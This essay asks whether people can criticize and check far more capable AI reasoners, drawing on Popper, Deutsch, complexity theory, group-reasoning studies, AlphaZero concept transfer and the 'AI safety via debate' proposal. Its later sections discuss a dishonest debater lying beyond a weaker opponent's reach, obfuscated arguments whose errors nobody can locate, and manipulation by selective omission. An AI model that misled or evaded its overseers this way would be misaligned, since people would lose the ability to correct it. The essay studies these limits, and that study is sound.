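# Whether humans can meaningfully criticize and check far more capable reasoners

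## What Popper asked of critics, and what a gap in ability changes

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described an open society as one whose members may criticize its rules, rulers and beliefs, and may change any of them without violence. He assumed that people, including very clever people, get a great deal wrong. A society therefore needs a working method of error correction, which means finding that a belief, policy or ruler is wrong and then changing it. Popper trusted mutual criticism to do this, because it lets each party expose and correct the other's errors.

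Popper had in mind humans arguing with other humans. Artificial intelligence (AI) could add a participant that argues much better than any of them. Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities or more, and a system well above the human level could presumably find many mistakes in what people believe. It is much less clear that people could find the mistakes in its reasoning, tell when it was misleading them, or stop it when it did harm. How worrying that is depends partly on what Popper's method demanded of critics, which in some respects was less than one might think.

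### Conjecture and refutation

Popper started from science. On his account scientists do not distill theories out of observations. They guess (Popper's word is "conjecture") and then look for observations that would show the guess to be wrong. The reason is a point of elementary logic. Suppose a theory T predicts an observation O. If O fails to occur, it follows that T is false. If O does occur, it does not follow that T is true, since some quite different theory may predict O as well. However many of its predictions come out right, a theory remains a conjecture that has survived so far. (Refutation is messier in practice than in logic, because a scientist who fails to see O must also rule out a faulty instrument or a mistaken background assumption.)

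This asymmetry favors the critic. Einstein needed years and a good deal of unfamiliar mathematics to arrive at general relativity. An astronomer could test one consequence of the theory by measuring, during an eclipse, the angle by which starlight bends as it passes the sun. He didn't have to be capable of inventing the theory, but he did have to know what angle it implied, and a weaker reasoner may end up taking a stronger one's word for that.

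Popper did not expect theorists to refute their own theories, so someone else has to try. He wrote that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and that no individual achieves it by trying to be objective (quoted in idiolect's blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity*, 2016). A scientist may be fully convinced that a theory is unassailable, but competitors will take that conviction as a challenge. They avoid mere quarreling by accepting experience as the arbiter, by which Popper meant observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. Shearmur's *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems* (2023) contrasts this with Descartes, who withdrew from company to work out what he could be most sure of. Popper's inquirer seeks out people with different presuppositions and expects to learn something from them.

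In the passage, Popper said that people can repeat the experiment and judge for themselves, provided they have learned how to understand and test scientific theories. For most of physics in 1945, that took some years at a university. He was not considering theories that a critic could never learn to understand or test, however long they studied.

### How to get rid of a ruler

Popper applied the same idea to politics. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, people in his open society use critical discussion to replace governments, much as scientists use it to replace hypotheses. He treated policies similarly, recommending what he called piecemeal social engineering. Shearmur explains that these changes need not be small, but people must be able to notice when one is going wrong and revise it.

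In *From the archives*, an essay for The Economist, Popper (1988) called on political philosophers to ask how a people can set up its state so as to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Since Plato, they had asked who should rule, and had answered the wisest, the best, the people or the workers.

Popper argued against rule by the wisest, which is the arrangement a superior reasoner invites. Suppose a state hands power to its wisest member. That person may conclude that the morally best person should rule instead, and the best person may conclude that the majority should. The majority may then vote for a tyrant, as has happened a number of times. Anyone who believes that the majority has the right to rule must then accept the tyrant, because the majority chose him, and also oppose him, because his rule is not majority rule. Popper avoided this contradiction by basing democracy on a resolve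 to avoid tyranny rather than on anyone's right to rule. He called a government a democracy if the ruled can dismiss it without bloodshed, for example at a general election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution.

This does not imply that voters will choose well. Popper accepted that a benevolent tyrant might adopt better policies than a democracy. He still preferred the democracy's bad policy, as long as people could work peacefully to change it. In 1988 he added that even a benevolent dictator robs everyone else of their responsibility. So showing him that a ruler reasoned better than its subjects would not have persuaded him to make that ruler irremovable.

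Popper was also inclined to think that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and he advised preparing for the worst of them. He said his case against asking "Who should rule?" did not depend on this opinion. His remedy of elections may depend on it more, because voters who remove wicked or incompetent rulers are mostly dealing with people no more capable than they are.

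He also thought institutions were not enough on their own. He compared them to fortresses, which need both a good design and a garrison. He wrote that democracy makes it possible to use reason in politics but cannot provide the reason, which has to come from the citizens.

### What citizens have to be able to do

Popper opened his first volume with a line from the Athenian statesman Pericles, who granted that few people can devise a policy but held that "we are all able to judge it." Below it, as the opposing view, he placed a passage in which Plato says that nobody should ever be without a leader, even in the smallest matter. Pericles expected citizens to be able to judge a war plan or a tax even if they could not devise one, so his claim depends largely on what judging involves.

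Popper returned to the line in 1988 and took it to mean only that people who have lived through a party's time in power, and felt the effects, are at least somewhat qualified to judge it. He admitted that they often misjudge it. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", when the government answers for its record and an opposition explains what the government should have done instead. He disliked proportional representation partly because coalitions make it hard for voters to know whom to blame.

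Popper used the word "criticism" for two activities that need different abilities. A physicist criticizes a theory by working out what follows from it and testing the result. A voter on election day, Popper's "Day of Judgment", criticizes a government by its effects, perhaps with some prompting from the opposition, and doesn't need to have followed the cabinet's reasoning. A gap in ability might ruin the physicist's kind of criticism and leave the voter's more or less intact, or the reverse if the effects were slow to appear or hard to trace.

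Popper believed that less able people could improve the plans of more able ones. Another of his epigraphs comes from the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who had never seen a plan that was not improved by the observations of people "much inferior in understanding" to whoever led the business. Popper also admired the scene in Plato's *Meno* in which Socrates teaches an uneducated slave a version of Pythagoras' theorem, because Socrates meant it to prove that any uneducated slave can grasp abstract matters. He also considered an obvious objection, which is to ask how the less good can control the better. He replied that this question presupposes an authority that Socrates never claimed for the wise, since Socratic wisdom consists in knowing how little one knows. This is a good answer to someone who merely claims to be wise, but it is weaker when a reasoner really is superior. Such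 a reasoner might be modest and invite everyone's criticism, but the invitation would not make anyone able to provide it.

Shearmur, a sympathetic critic who has written at length on Popper's political thought, has the more practical objection that Popper never made clear which institutions would let ordinary people's criticism take effect. Elections remove governments, but the next government learns very little from the vote about what was wrong with the policy. Shearmur wants people to criticize the policy itself, rather than express how they feel about it, and he doubts that Western democracies have an effective channel for that. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he thinks social media have made it harder for people with different views to learn from one another. His objection doesn't undermine Popper's account of removing rulers, but it weakens the hope that anyone might contribute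 a pertinent criticism and see it acted on.

Shearmur also complains that Popper never dealt with a major point of Plato's, that some ideas are better than others and that their merits may be hard for some people to grasp. For example, a sensible policy on immigration or population may rest on technical results in demography that conflict with most people's intuitions. He concludes that a sophisticated open society needs a certain critical deference to experts, where deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without assessing the reasons for it. He concedes that Popper would not have welcomed this. Shearmur's experts are human demographers and economists, so at least part of the difficulty existed before AI.

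### Three tasks and three kinds of gap

Checking a more able reasoner can mean evaluating its arguments, detecting manipulation, or holding it to account, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a finance minister wants to raise the retirement age. Citizens can evaluate her argument by asking whether its premises are true and support the conclusion. They can watch for manipulation by asking what she is doing to her listeners. They can hold her to account by finding out what she did and what resulted, and then imposing some consequence, with dismissal as the last resort.

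Persuasion is changing someone's mind through communication, by whatever mix of reasons and other influence. Manipulation is changing someone's mind by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. A minister who wins support for raising the retirement age by laying out the pension forecasts has persuaded people. If she leaves out the one forecast that undermines her case, expecting her audience to assume there isn't one, she has manipulated them, even if every figure she gave was correct and the policy is right. People can also make terrible arguments in good faith. Because manipulation can lead people to true beliefs using accurate figures, finding no flaw in an argument does not show that the speaker is honest.

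Accountability can work where both of the other tasks fail. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still learn that the surgeon's patients die more often than other surgeons' patients, and go elsewhere. This point matters a great deal to philosophers who study how novices choose between experts. But accountability works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the right agent, and if that agent cannot block the dismissal.

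There is also more than one kind of capability gap, meaning a difference in reasoning ability between the person or system that argues and the one that must judge. The most familiar is a gap in knowledge, like that between a physician and a patient. This gap can be wide, but the patient could in principle go to medical school or, more realistically, ask another physician. Popper's proviso about learning to test theories covers this case.

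The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished speed from quality. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would get through 8,000 hours of human work in an eight-hour day, which is about four years' work at 2,000 hours a year. Its critics could follow any single step but not all of them, so they would have to check a sample, slow the system down, or find help. Election day, which Popper called a Day of Judgment, runs into trouble here as well, because it comes only every few years and such a system could do a whole term's work in a day.

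Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human's and vastly smarter. He compares the gap to the one between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. More time would not help a chimpanzee follow an argument about interest rates. If an AGI were that far beyond people, more study or time would not help them evaluate its arguments, and they might not recognize when it was manipulating them, though they might still notice some of the effects. The physicist David Deutsch, who extends Popper's account to AGI, denies that any mind could be so far beyond humans.

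Present AI systems are ahead of most people in some fields and behind in others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks. For METR's update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind their coding. In the same round of tests, Newsroom America reports, they did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good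 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its own employees.

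## The view that no reasoner is beyond human criticism in principle

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, has an answer for people who fear that they would be to an AGI as insects are to humans. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay of 2019, gives it in a few sentences. It is easier to examine in steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other computer.
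3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. So a human brain can think anything an AGI can, unless it runs out of time or memory.
5. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as an AGI has.

If all of this is true, a person could eventually follow any reasoning an AGI produced and look for the mistakes in it. Mutual criticism would still be possible, however able the AGI was. (Deutsch would also admit AGIs to the open society as full members, because he thinks they would be people.)

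### What a universal computer can do

The claim that one computer can emulate any other is very secure. Alan Turing proved the original version in 1936. He imagined a machine that reads a long tape one symbol at a time and follows a short table of rules for what to write and whether to move left or right. A different table makes a different machine, so one might add numbers and another might sort them. Turing showed that a machine with one fixed table can imitate any other machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine, which we would now call a program.

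The elementary operations can be very simple. NAND, for example, takes two bits (each a 0 or a 1) and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. When both inputs are the same bit, it returns the opposite bit, so it works as a "not". A NAND followed by that "not" works as an "and". Engineers can build any logic circuit out of NANDs, and by adding enough memory, they can build a general-purpose computer.

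In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch points out that manufacturers used to build special circuits to run washing machines, but now find it cheaper to buy a universal chip and program it. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that it would be unwise to play video games on that chip, and Deutsch agreed that some hardware, such as whatever connects the machine to its user, will always be specialized. His point was that, with enough added memory, the chip could also do the game's calculations, although each frame might take a long time.

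People are universal at least in the sense that a person with a pencil and plenty of paper and patience can follow Turing's rules by hand. Turing had human clerks in mind when he designed the machine. A universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no physical object has. Deutsch told Pinker that his computer is a very good approximation because he doesn't run into its limits in ordinary use. Some of his critics on internet forums answer that people constantly run into the limits of their brains, and that nobody can wipe a brain and load new software.

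### From computing to explaining

Deutsch claims that people can do much more than follow rules. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can come to explain anything that can be explained. They do this as Popper described, by guessing and then criticizing the guesses.

The Church-Turing thesis isn't enough to establish this view. It holds roughly that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation that anything can, and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an admiring essay, derives the view from it. But a universal computer can't necessarily create explanations. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a LessWrong post that draws on Popper and Deutsch, says that a dog's brain is a universal computer and also that a dog cannot create any knowledge. An explainer also needs the right program, and we need a separate reason to think that the human program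 has no limits.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that his argument has a hardware half and a software half. Part of his case for the software half is that a brain contains nothing except more brain. If mathematical insight depended on a special region that someone was born without, a device could replace that region by computing the same electrical and chemical signals it would have passed to its neighbors. This may well be right, but the person would then have a new part, and nobody has shown that they could have had the insight without it.

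Deutsch's other argument is about the burden of proof. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that some of reality is beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replied that if extra speed and memory would not help, Rees is really claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is close to appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his own view. He thinks that anyone who declares something impossible has to explain why. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who says that people will never understand consciousness, but less reasonable for someone who says only that we don't know how far human understanding reaches, because that person hasn't declared anything impossible.

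The LessWrong post also argues that the ability to explain is all or nothing. Guessing and criticizing work on any problem, and it would be harder to build a mind that could do them only for some problems than one that could do them for all. If so, people already have the whole ability and an AGI could not have more of it. One commenter on *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* objected that the robot scientists Adam and Eve propose hypotheses about yeast, design experiments to refute them and run the experiments in an automated laboratory, though they can't do much else. Patel gave Deutsch the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently to test a theory about doors. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes supply a sophisticated program for jumping at things, and that the cat creates nothing. I don't expect either example to persuade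 someone who holds this view, since they can always credit the knowledge to the programmers or the genes. But if the ability does come in degrees, people might not have the highest degree of it.

Step 4 of Deutsch's argument also uses "think" where "compute" would be safer. A clerk who emulated an AGI by hand for many years and wrote out its proof of a new theorem would have carried out every step of the AGI's thinking, but might have no idea what the theorem was about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following English instructions. One forum critic imagines himself in kindergarten, able to perform every operation in Boolean logic without knowing why he was performing them. The clerk might catch a slip in the AGI's arithmetic, but wouldn't notice that it had proved the wrong theorem.

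Deutsch's defenders correctly reply that he never equated understanding with computing. This means that Turing's result shows only that people could execute an AGI's reasoning, and the claim that they could understand it depends on the arguments about missing brain parts and the burden of proof.

### A million steps

Deutsch's exception for speed and memory can matter a lot. Suppose an AGI recommends a new banking law and defends it with an argument of a million steps, each of which an educated person can check in one minute. One person would need about 16,700 hours to check them all, or a little over eight years at 2,000 hours a year, which is probably longer than Parliament would want to wait before voting.

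A thousand people could check a thousand steps each and finish in about 17 hours, or two long working days. This lends some support to Deutsch's view, because people have closed a gap in speed without new technology. But none of them has understood the whole argument. Suppose the word "deposit" includes money-market funds in step 12,000 and excludes them in step 700,000. Each step might look fine to the person checking it, even though the argument is invalid. A careful team would have someone compare definitions and might well catch this. It would have more trouble catching an omission, such as a kind of bank run the AGI never considered, because there would be no step to check.

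Deutsch could fairly object that people can understand an argument without reading every line. Mathematicians who understand a long proof tend to remember the main ideas and can reconstruct much of the rest. Forty pages explaining the main ideas of the banking argument would be far more useful to parliament than a thousand checkers' reports. But if the AGI writes those pages, people have to trust that they match the argument or find some way to check.

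Checking gets harder if the arguments keep coming. A system that reasons a thousand times faster than a person would produce the million steps in about 17 hours. If it ran day and night, keeping up with it would take roughly 4,400 people working ordinary hours. In the comments on Häggström's blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), a reader quotes a follower of Deutsch who says, as reassurance, that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people.

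In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch and Pinker agree that the AGI would need to do experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. An AGI with a new cancer drug would have to wait for the trial, which would give people time to examine its reasoning. The LessWrong post goes further and denies that hardware speed limits the growth of knowledge much at all, since bad ideas can hold back a fast mind as well as a slow one. That may be true of discovery, but it is less reassuring about persuasion or legal argument, where a fast reasoner can produce a great deal without waiting for any experiment.

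### Slow learners and chess champions

People already differ a great deal in what they can follow, and Patel thinks this counts against Deutsch. In a 2022 essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel argued that the idea of universal explainers cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. He put a version of this to Deutsch in the interview, asking whether people who cannot total a bank deposit slip could explain quantum computing. By his account, that describes the 21 to 24 percent of Americans who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey.

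Deutsch said that people who can't read a form could still learn physics, unless they have brain damage. A shortfall that affects a quarter of the population must be in the software, he said, by which he means ideas, habits and wants. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak. People who can't read a form might likewise have to absorb much of a new culture before they could learn physics.

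Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, nearly as closely as one person's scores on two different days, and that this suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that identical twins might share some trait that leads adults to treat them alike without noticing. Patel found it odd that parents should respond so reliably to a trait that researchers have never found. Deutsch's suggestion is possible, but he offered no evidence for it. However, a high correlation between twins doesn't show that slower learners could never learn the same things as faster ones. Who is right may not matter much for checking an AGI, because a voter who could understand a monetary policy only after ten years in a different culture can't criticize it at this year's election.

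Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects more bluntly. Deutsch wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity* that there can be no superhuman minds as such, and that humans and AIs will never be other than equal "in every important sense." Häggström answered in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) that even if Deutsch is right about the reach of human intelligence, people have plenty of shortcomings now. Robots might still be able to exterminate humans, which he would count as an important inequality. Häggström added in the comments on his blog that, by Deutsch's reasoning, he could not lose a game of chess to Magnus Carlsen.

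An anonymous reader objected that Deutsch never said universal explainers can't lose. The reader has a point, because Deutsch writes in his essay that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are." But "every important sense" is still much too strong, as the Carlsen example illustrates. A decent club player will lose to Carlsen but may be able to understand much of the game the next day with the help of Carlsen's notes. People who review an AGI's decision a year later are in a similar position to the club player with the notes. If they need to stop the AGI while it is acting, they are in the club player's position during the game.

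### If people get their upgrade later

Deutsch's main reply to worries about speed and memory is that people will have the same hardware. People have used technology to think since they invented writing and tallying, and he expects this to lead to add-ons for the brain. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the same technology, to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily.

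There is good reason to doubt this. An engineer can put a faster chip into a data center as soon as it arrives, but adding one to a person's thinking requires learning how neurons encode thoughts, designing a device that can join in, and showing that it is safe. Deutsch himself says that we don't yet know enough about the brain. If AGI came first and ran a thousand times faster than human thought, a ten-year delay would give it the equivalent of 10,000 years of thinking. An AGI might speed up the research, but people would then be relying on it to design the equipment they meant to use to check it.

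People also wouldn't all get the add-ons at once. The first to have them would be far more capable than their neighbors, who would then have to criticize augmented humans as well as AGIs. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, includes the objection that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence rather than preserve the human one. That objection seems hasty, since a person who gained memory gradually might remain the same person. But they might still be unable to explain their new ideas to anyone without the add-on, so their understanding wouldn't help other voters judge for themselves.

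None of this refutes Deutsch's claim about what is possible in principle, but it does mean the claim offers little protection in the years between the arrival of AGI and the upgrade. Nobody knows how many years that would be.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People without cognitive enhancements can learn some of what a superhuman machine has discovered, at least in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

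AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector *v*, a list of numbers with as few large entries as possible, that satisfied this condition:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every move *t*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's list of numbers at move *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is its list at the same move of a rejected line. Such a vector represents something, perhaps the activity of the pieces, that stays at least as high along the preferred line as along the rejected one. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids. They called each of these vectors a concept.

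Many of the concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly failed to find the right moves, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because these fit AlphaZero's games no better than games between humans.

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Three of the grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each round, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent afterward. Their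 scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's new position weakened the black king enough for White to trade its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and come out ahead. Human players learn early not to make that trade, so a grandmaster could easily miss the idea. Once somebody lays out the moves, people can see why the extra bishop move mattered.

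This gives Deutsch's view some support, and in one way more than it needs, since he doesn't think a chess program understands anything. But the study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who did the puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected concepts that another program could learn.

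Other chess programs may be harder to learn from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. The usual human vocabulary therefore describes the deeper layers less well, though people might still be able to learn what they contain.

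The teaching study also tested whether grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often, which is easier than criticizing it. The researchers counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. To test whether the grandmasters could criticize AlphaZero, someone would have to insert bad moves into its solutions and count how many the grandmasters caught.

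## The view that people can judge arguments they could not produce

If checking an argument is usually much easier than finding it, people could keep catching an AGI's mistakes without being able to match its ideas. They might be able to do this even if Deutsch is wrong about how much humans can understand. For example, a grandmaster who would never have found AlphaZero's best move might still notice if someone replaced it with a blunder. Pericles similarly hoped that citizens could judge a policy they could not have devised.

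### Three years of Sundays

In the seventeenth century, the French friar Marin Mersenne wrongly claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, meaning that only 1 and itself divide it. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Cole silently worked out on the blackboard that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Then he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number.

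Years later a colleague asked Cole how long he had taken to find the two factors. He answered "Three years of Sundays", according to the Mathematical Association of America. At eight hours a Sunday, that is about 1,250 hours. His silent lecture lasted almost an hour, according to ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016), but someone could probably check the multiplication alone in fifteen minutes, without knowing how Cole had found the factors or whether he was trustworthy.

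Édouard Lucas had already shown in 1876 that the number was not prime, but without finding its factors, according to PrimePages' *193707721* (2005). To accept Lucas's result, people had to follow his proof or take a mathematician's word for it, but they could check Cole's by multiplying the factors he found.

Computer scientists describe the difference by asking how fast the work grows. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Long multiplication does, because doubling the number of digits makes it only about four times as long. Trying every possible factor up to the square root does not, because every two extra digits make the search ten times as long. (Cleverer methods exist, and a computer can now factor Cole's number in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*. But nobody has published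 one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.)

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has some evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the answer to "Does 2⁶⁷ − 1 have a factor between 1 and a billion?" is "yes", and anyone who doubts it can divide by 193,707,721. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains questions that are not in P, which would mean that finding an answer is harder than checking it for some problems.

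NP covers only some ordinary arguments. A dispatcher can show that a route through fifty towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometers by adding up the distances. If she claims that no shorter route exists, nobody knows a general way to give evidence that is as easy to check. An AGI that recommends a banking law is making a similar claim, that the law is better than the alternatives. Members of Parliament may also disagree about what would make a banking law better, whereas the meaning of "shorter" is clear.

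### Better critics than authors

People may also be better at checking one another's arguments than at producing their own. In *Why do humans reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. On this account, speakers look for points on one side because they want to convince people, while listeners should be fairer because they do best by accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2016) says that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments but "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's.

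One of Mercier's examples is a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and then find reasons to believe it. The correct answer is 5 cents. Simple addition would show them the mistake, because a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, but people tend not to check their own answers this way.

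People reason better in groups than alone. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Many people pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7 because, as Popper argued about theories, testing a rule means looking for cases that could refute it. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

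Only about 10 percent of people solve the puzzle alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had groups of students discuss it, 80 percent of the groups solved it, as Mercier and Sperber report. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu (2007) found a smaller improvement, from 9 to 50 percent. Transcripts show that most students gave up their first answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so they don't seem to have simply deferred to whoever looked cleverest. Some groups also succeeded without needing a member who knew the answer at the start. If each person has a 10 percent chance of solving the puzzle, a group of five has only a 41 percent chance of including anyone who has solved it.

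This is good evidence that people can recognize a sound argument they failed to think of. But anyone can demonstrate the puzzle's answer in a minute, the students had no reason to defend a wrong one, and the student who explained the 7 was not vastly more able than the others. Mercier and Sperber add that discussion tends to harden opinions when everybody already agrees, because nobody looks for flaws. The same may happen to a citizen who consults an agreeable AI adviser.

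### Two machines and a judge

A judge who cannot find the flaws in an AGI's argument might get another AGI to look for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to do this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping it would let people supervise systems much more capable than themselves. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Developers train the systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

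"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. The judge can't tell whether anywhere is better, so Bob, the second debater, proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of Bali or know anything about passports.

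An opponent like Bob could also help with the banking argument, by naming the kind of bank run that the first AGI never considered.

Opponents can also save the judge a lot of reading. Suppose Alice forecasts how much money a pension fund will hold in 1,024 months, or a little over 85 years. For each month, she takes the previous month's balance, adds interest and contributions, and subtracts pensions. Bob thinks her final figure is wrong, and the judge has no time to check all 1,024 months.

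Alice therefore has to state the balance after month 512. If Bob agrees with that figure, they look for a mistake in the later months, and if he disagrees, they look in the earlier ones. Either way, 512 months remain in dispute. Alice then states the balance halfway through those months, and they keep halving the range until one month is left. After ten halvings they agree about the balance at the end of, say, month 700 and disagree about month 701. The judge does the arithmetic for that month and declares a winner. If Alice was right, she can give the correct balance every time, and Bob will end up challenging a month that is correct. An argument of a million steps would need only twenty halvings.

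This works because the forecast follows a fixed rule. If investment returns were random, a dishonest Alice could choose a slightly lucky return for every month. Each would look plausible on its own, but 1,024 lucky months would make the final balance absurdly high. Irving and colleagues had no general answer to this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented debate designs that can handle systems with randomness.

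### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how far such debates could reach in principle. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure *H*, which answers yes or no, and considered what it could settle with more and more help:

*H*(*q*): the judge answers question *q* alone.

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*): Alice offers evidence *x*, and the judge checks it.

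∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*): Alice offers *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge decides.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The first line gives the class P and the second gives NP. On the third line, the answer is yes if Alice can say something that Bob has no good reply to. That covers claims like the dispatcher's, because Bob can reply to "no shorter route exists" by producing a shorter route if there is one.

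If the debaters can take a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. An example is whether the first player can force a win at Go within a set number of moves. There are too many possible games to write out, but two perfect players could settle the question by playing one game while a novice checked the rules and counted the score.

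The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that neither debater ever misses the best reply. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to play optimally. They also worried about the judges, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice were much more capable than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute, so Irving and colleagues proposed using two copies of the same system as the debaters.

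Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge ends up checking one inference full of words they have never seen. The judge would be rather like the clerk who emulated an AGI by hand without knowing what its theorem was about. They expected readers to find this uncomfortable. The judge might still reach the right verdict, because Bob is responsible for noticing if Alice has proved the wrong theorem.

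Their first experiment used a simple program as the judge, which identified 59.4 percent of handwritten digits from six random pixels of each. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. This fell to 74.4 percent when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance. The result shows that an opponent can help a weak judge, at least when neither side can fake the evidence. It tells us little about people listening to arguments, which researchers such as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) have studied directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

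### When neither debater can find the mistake

In the pension debate, Bob can work out the correct balance for any month. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that debaters often lack this ability. When they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called these obfuscated arguments.

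Someone can know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. In 1876, Lucas knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime, so it had to have a factor between 1 and its square root, which is about 12 billion. Suppose an opponent had insisted that it was prime, claiming both that it had no factor up to 500 million and that it had none from there to 12 billion. Lucas would have known that at least one claim was false, but not which. (The first was false, as Cole's factors show.) He could have asked the opponent to divide the range again, but he still wouldn't have known which part to challenge.

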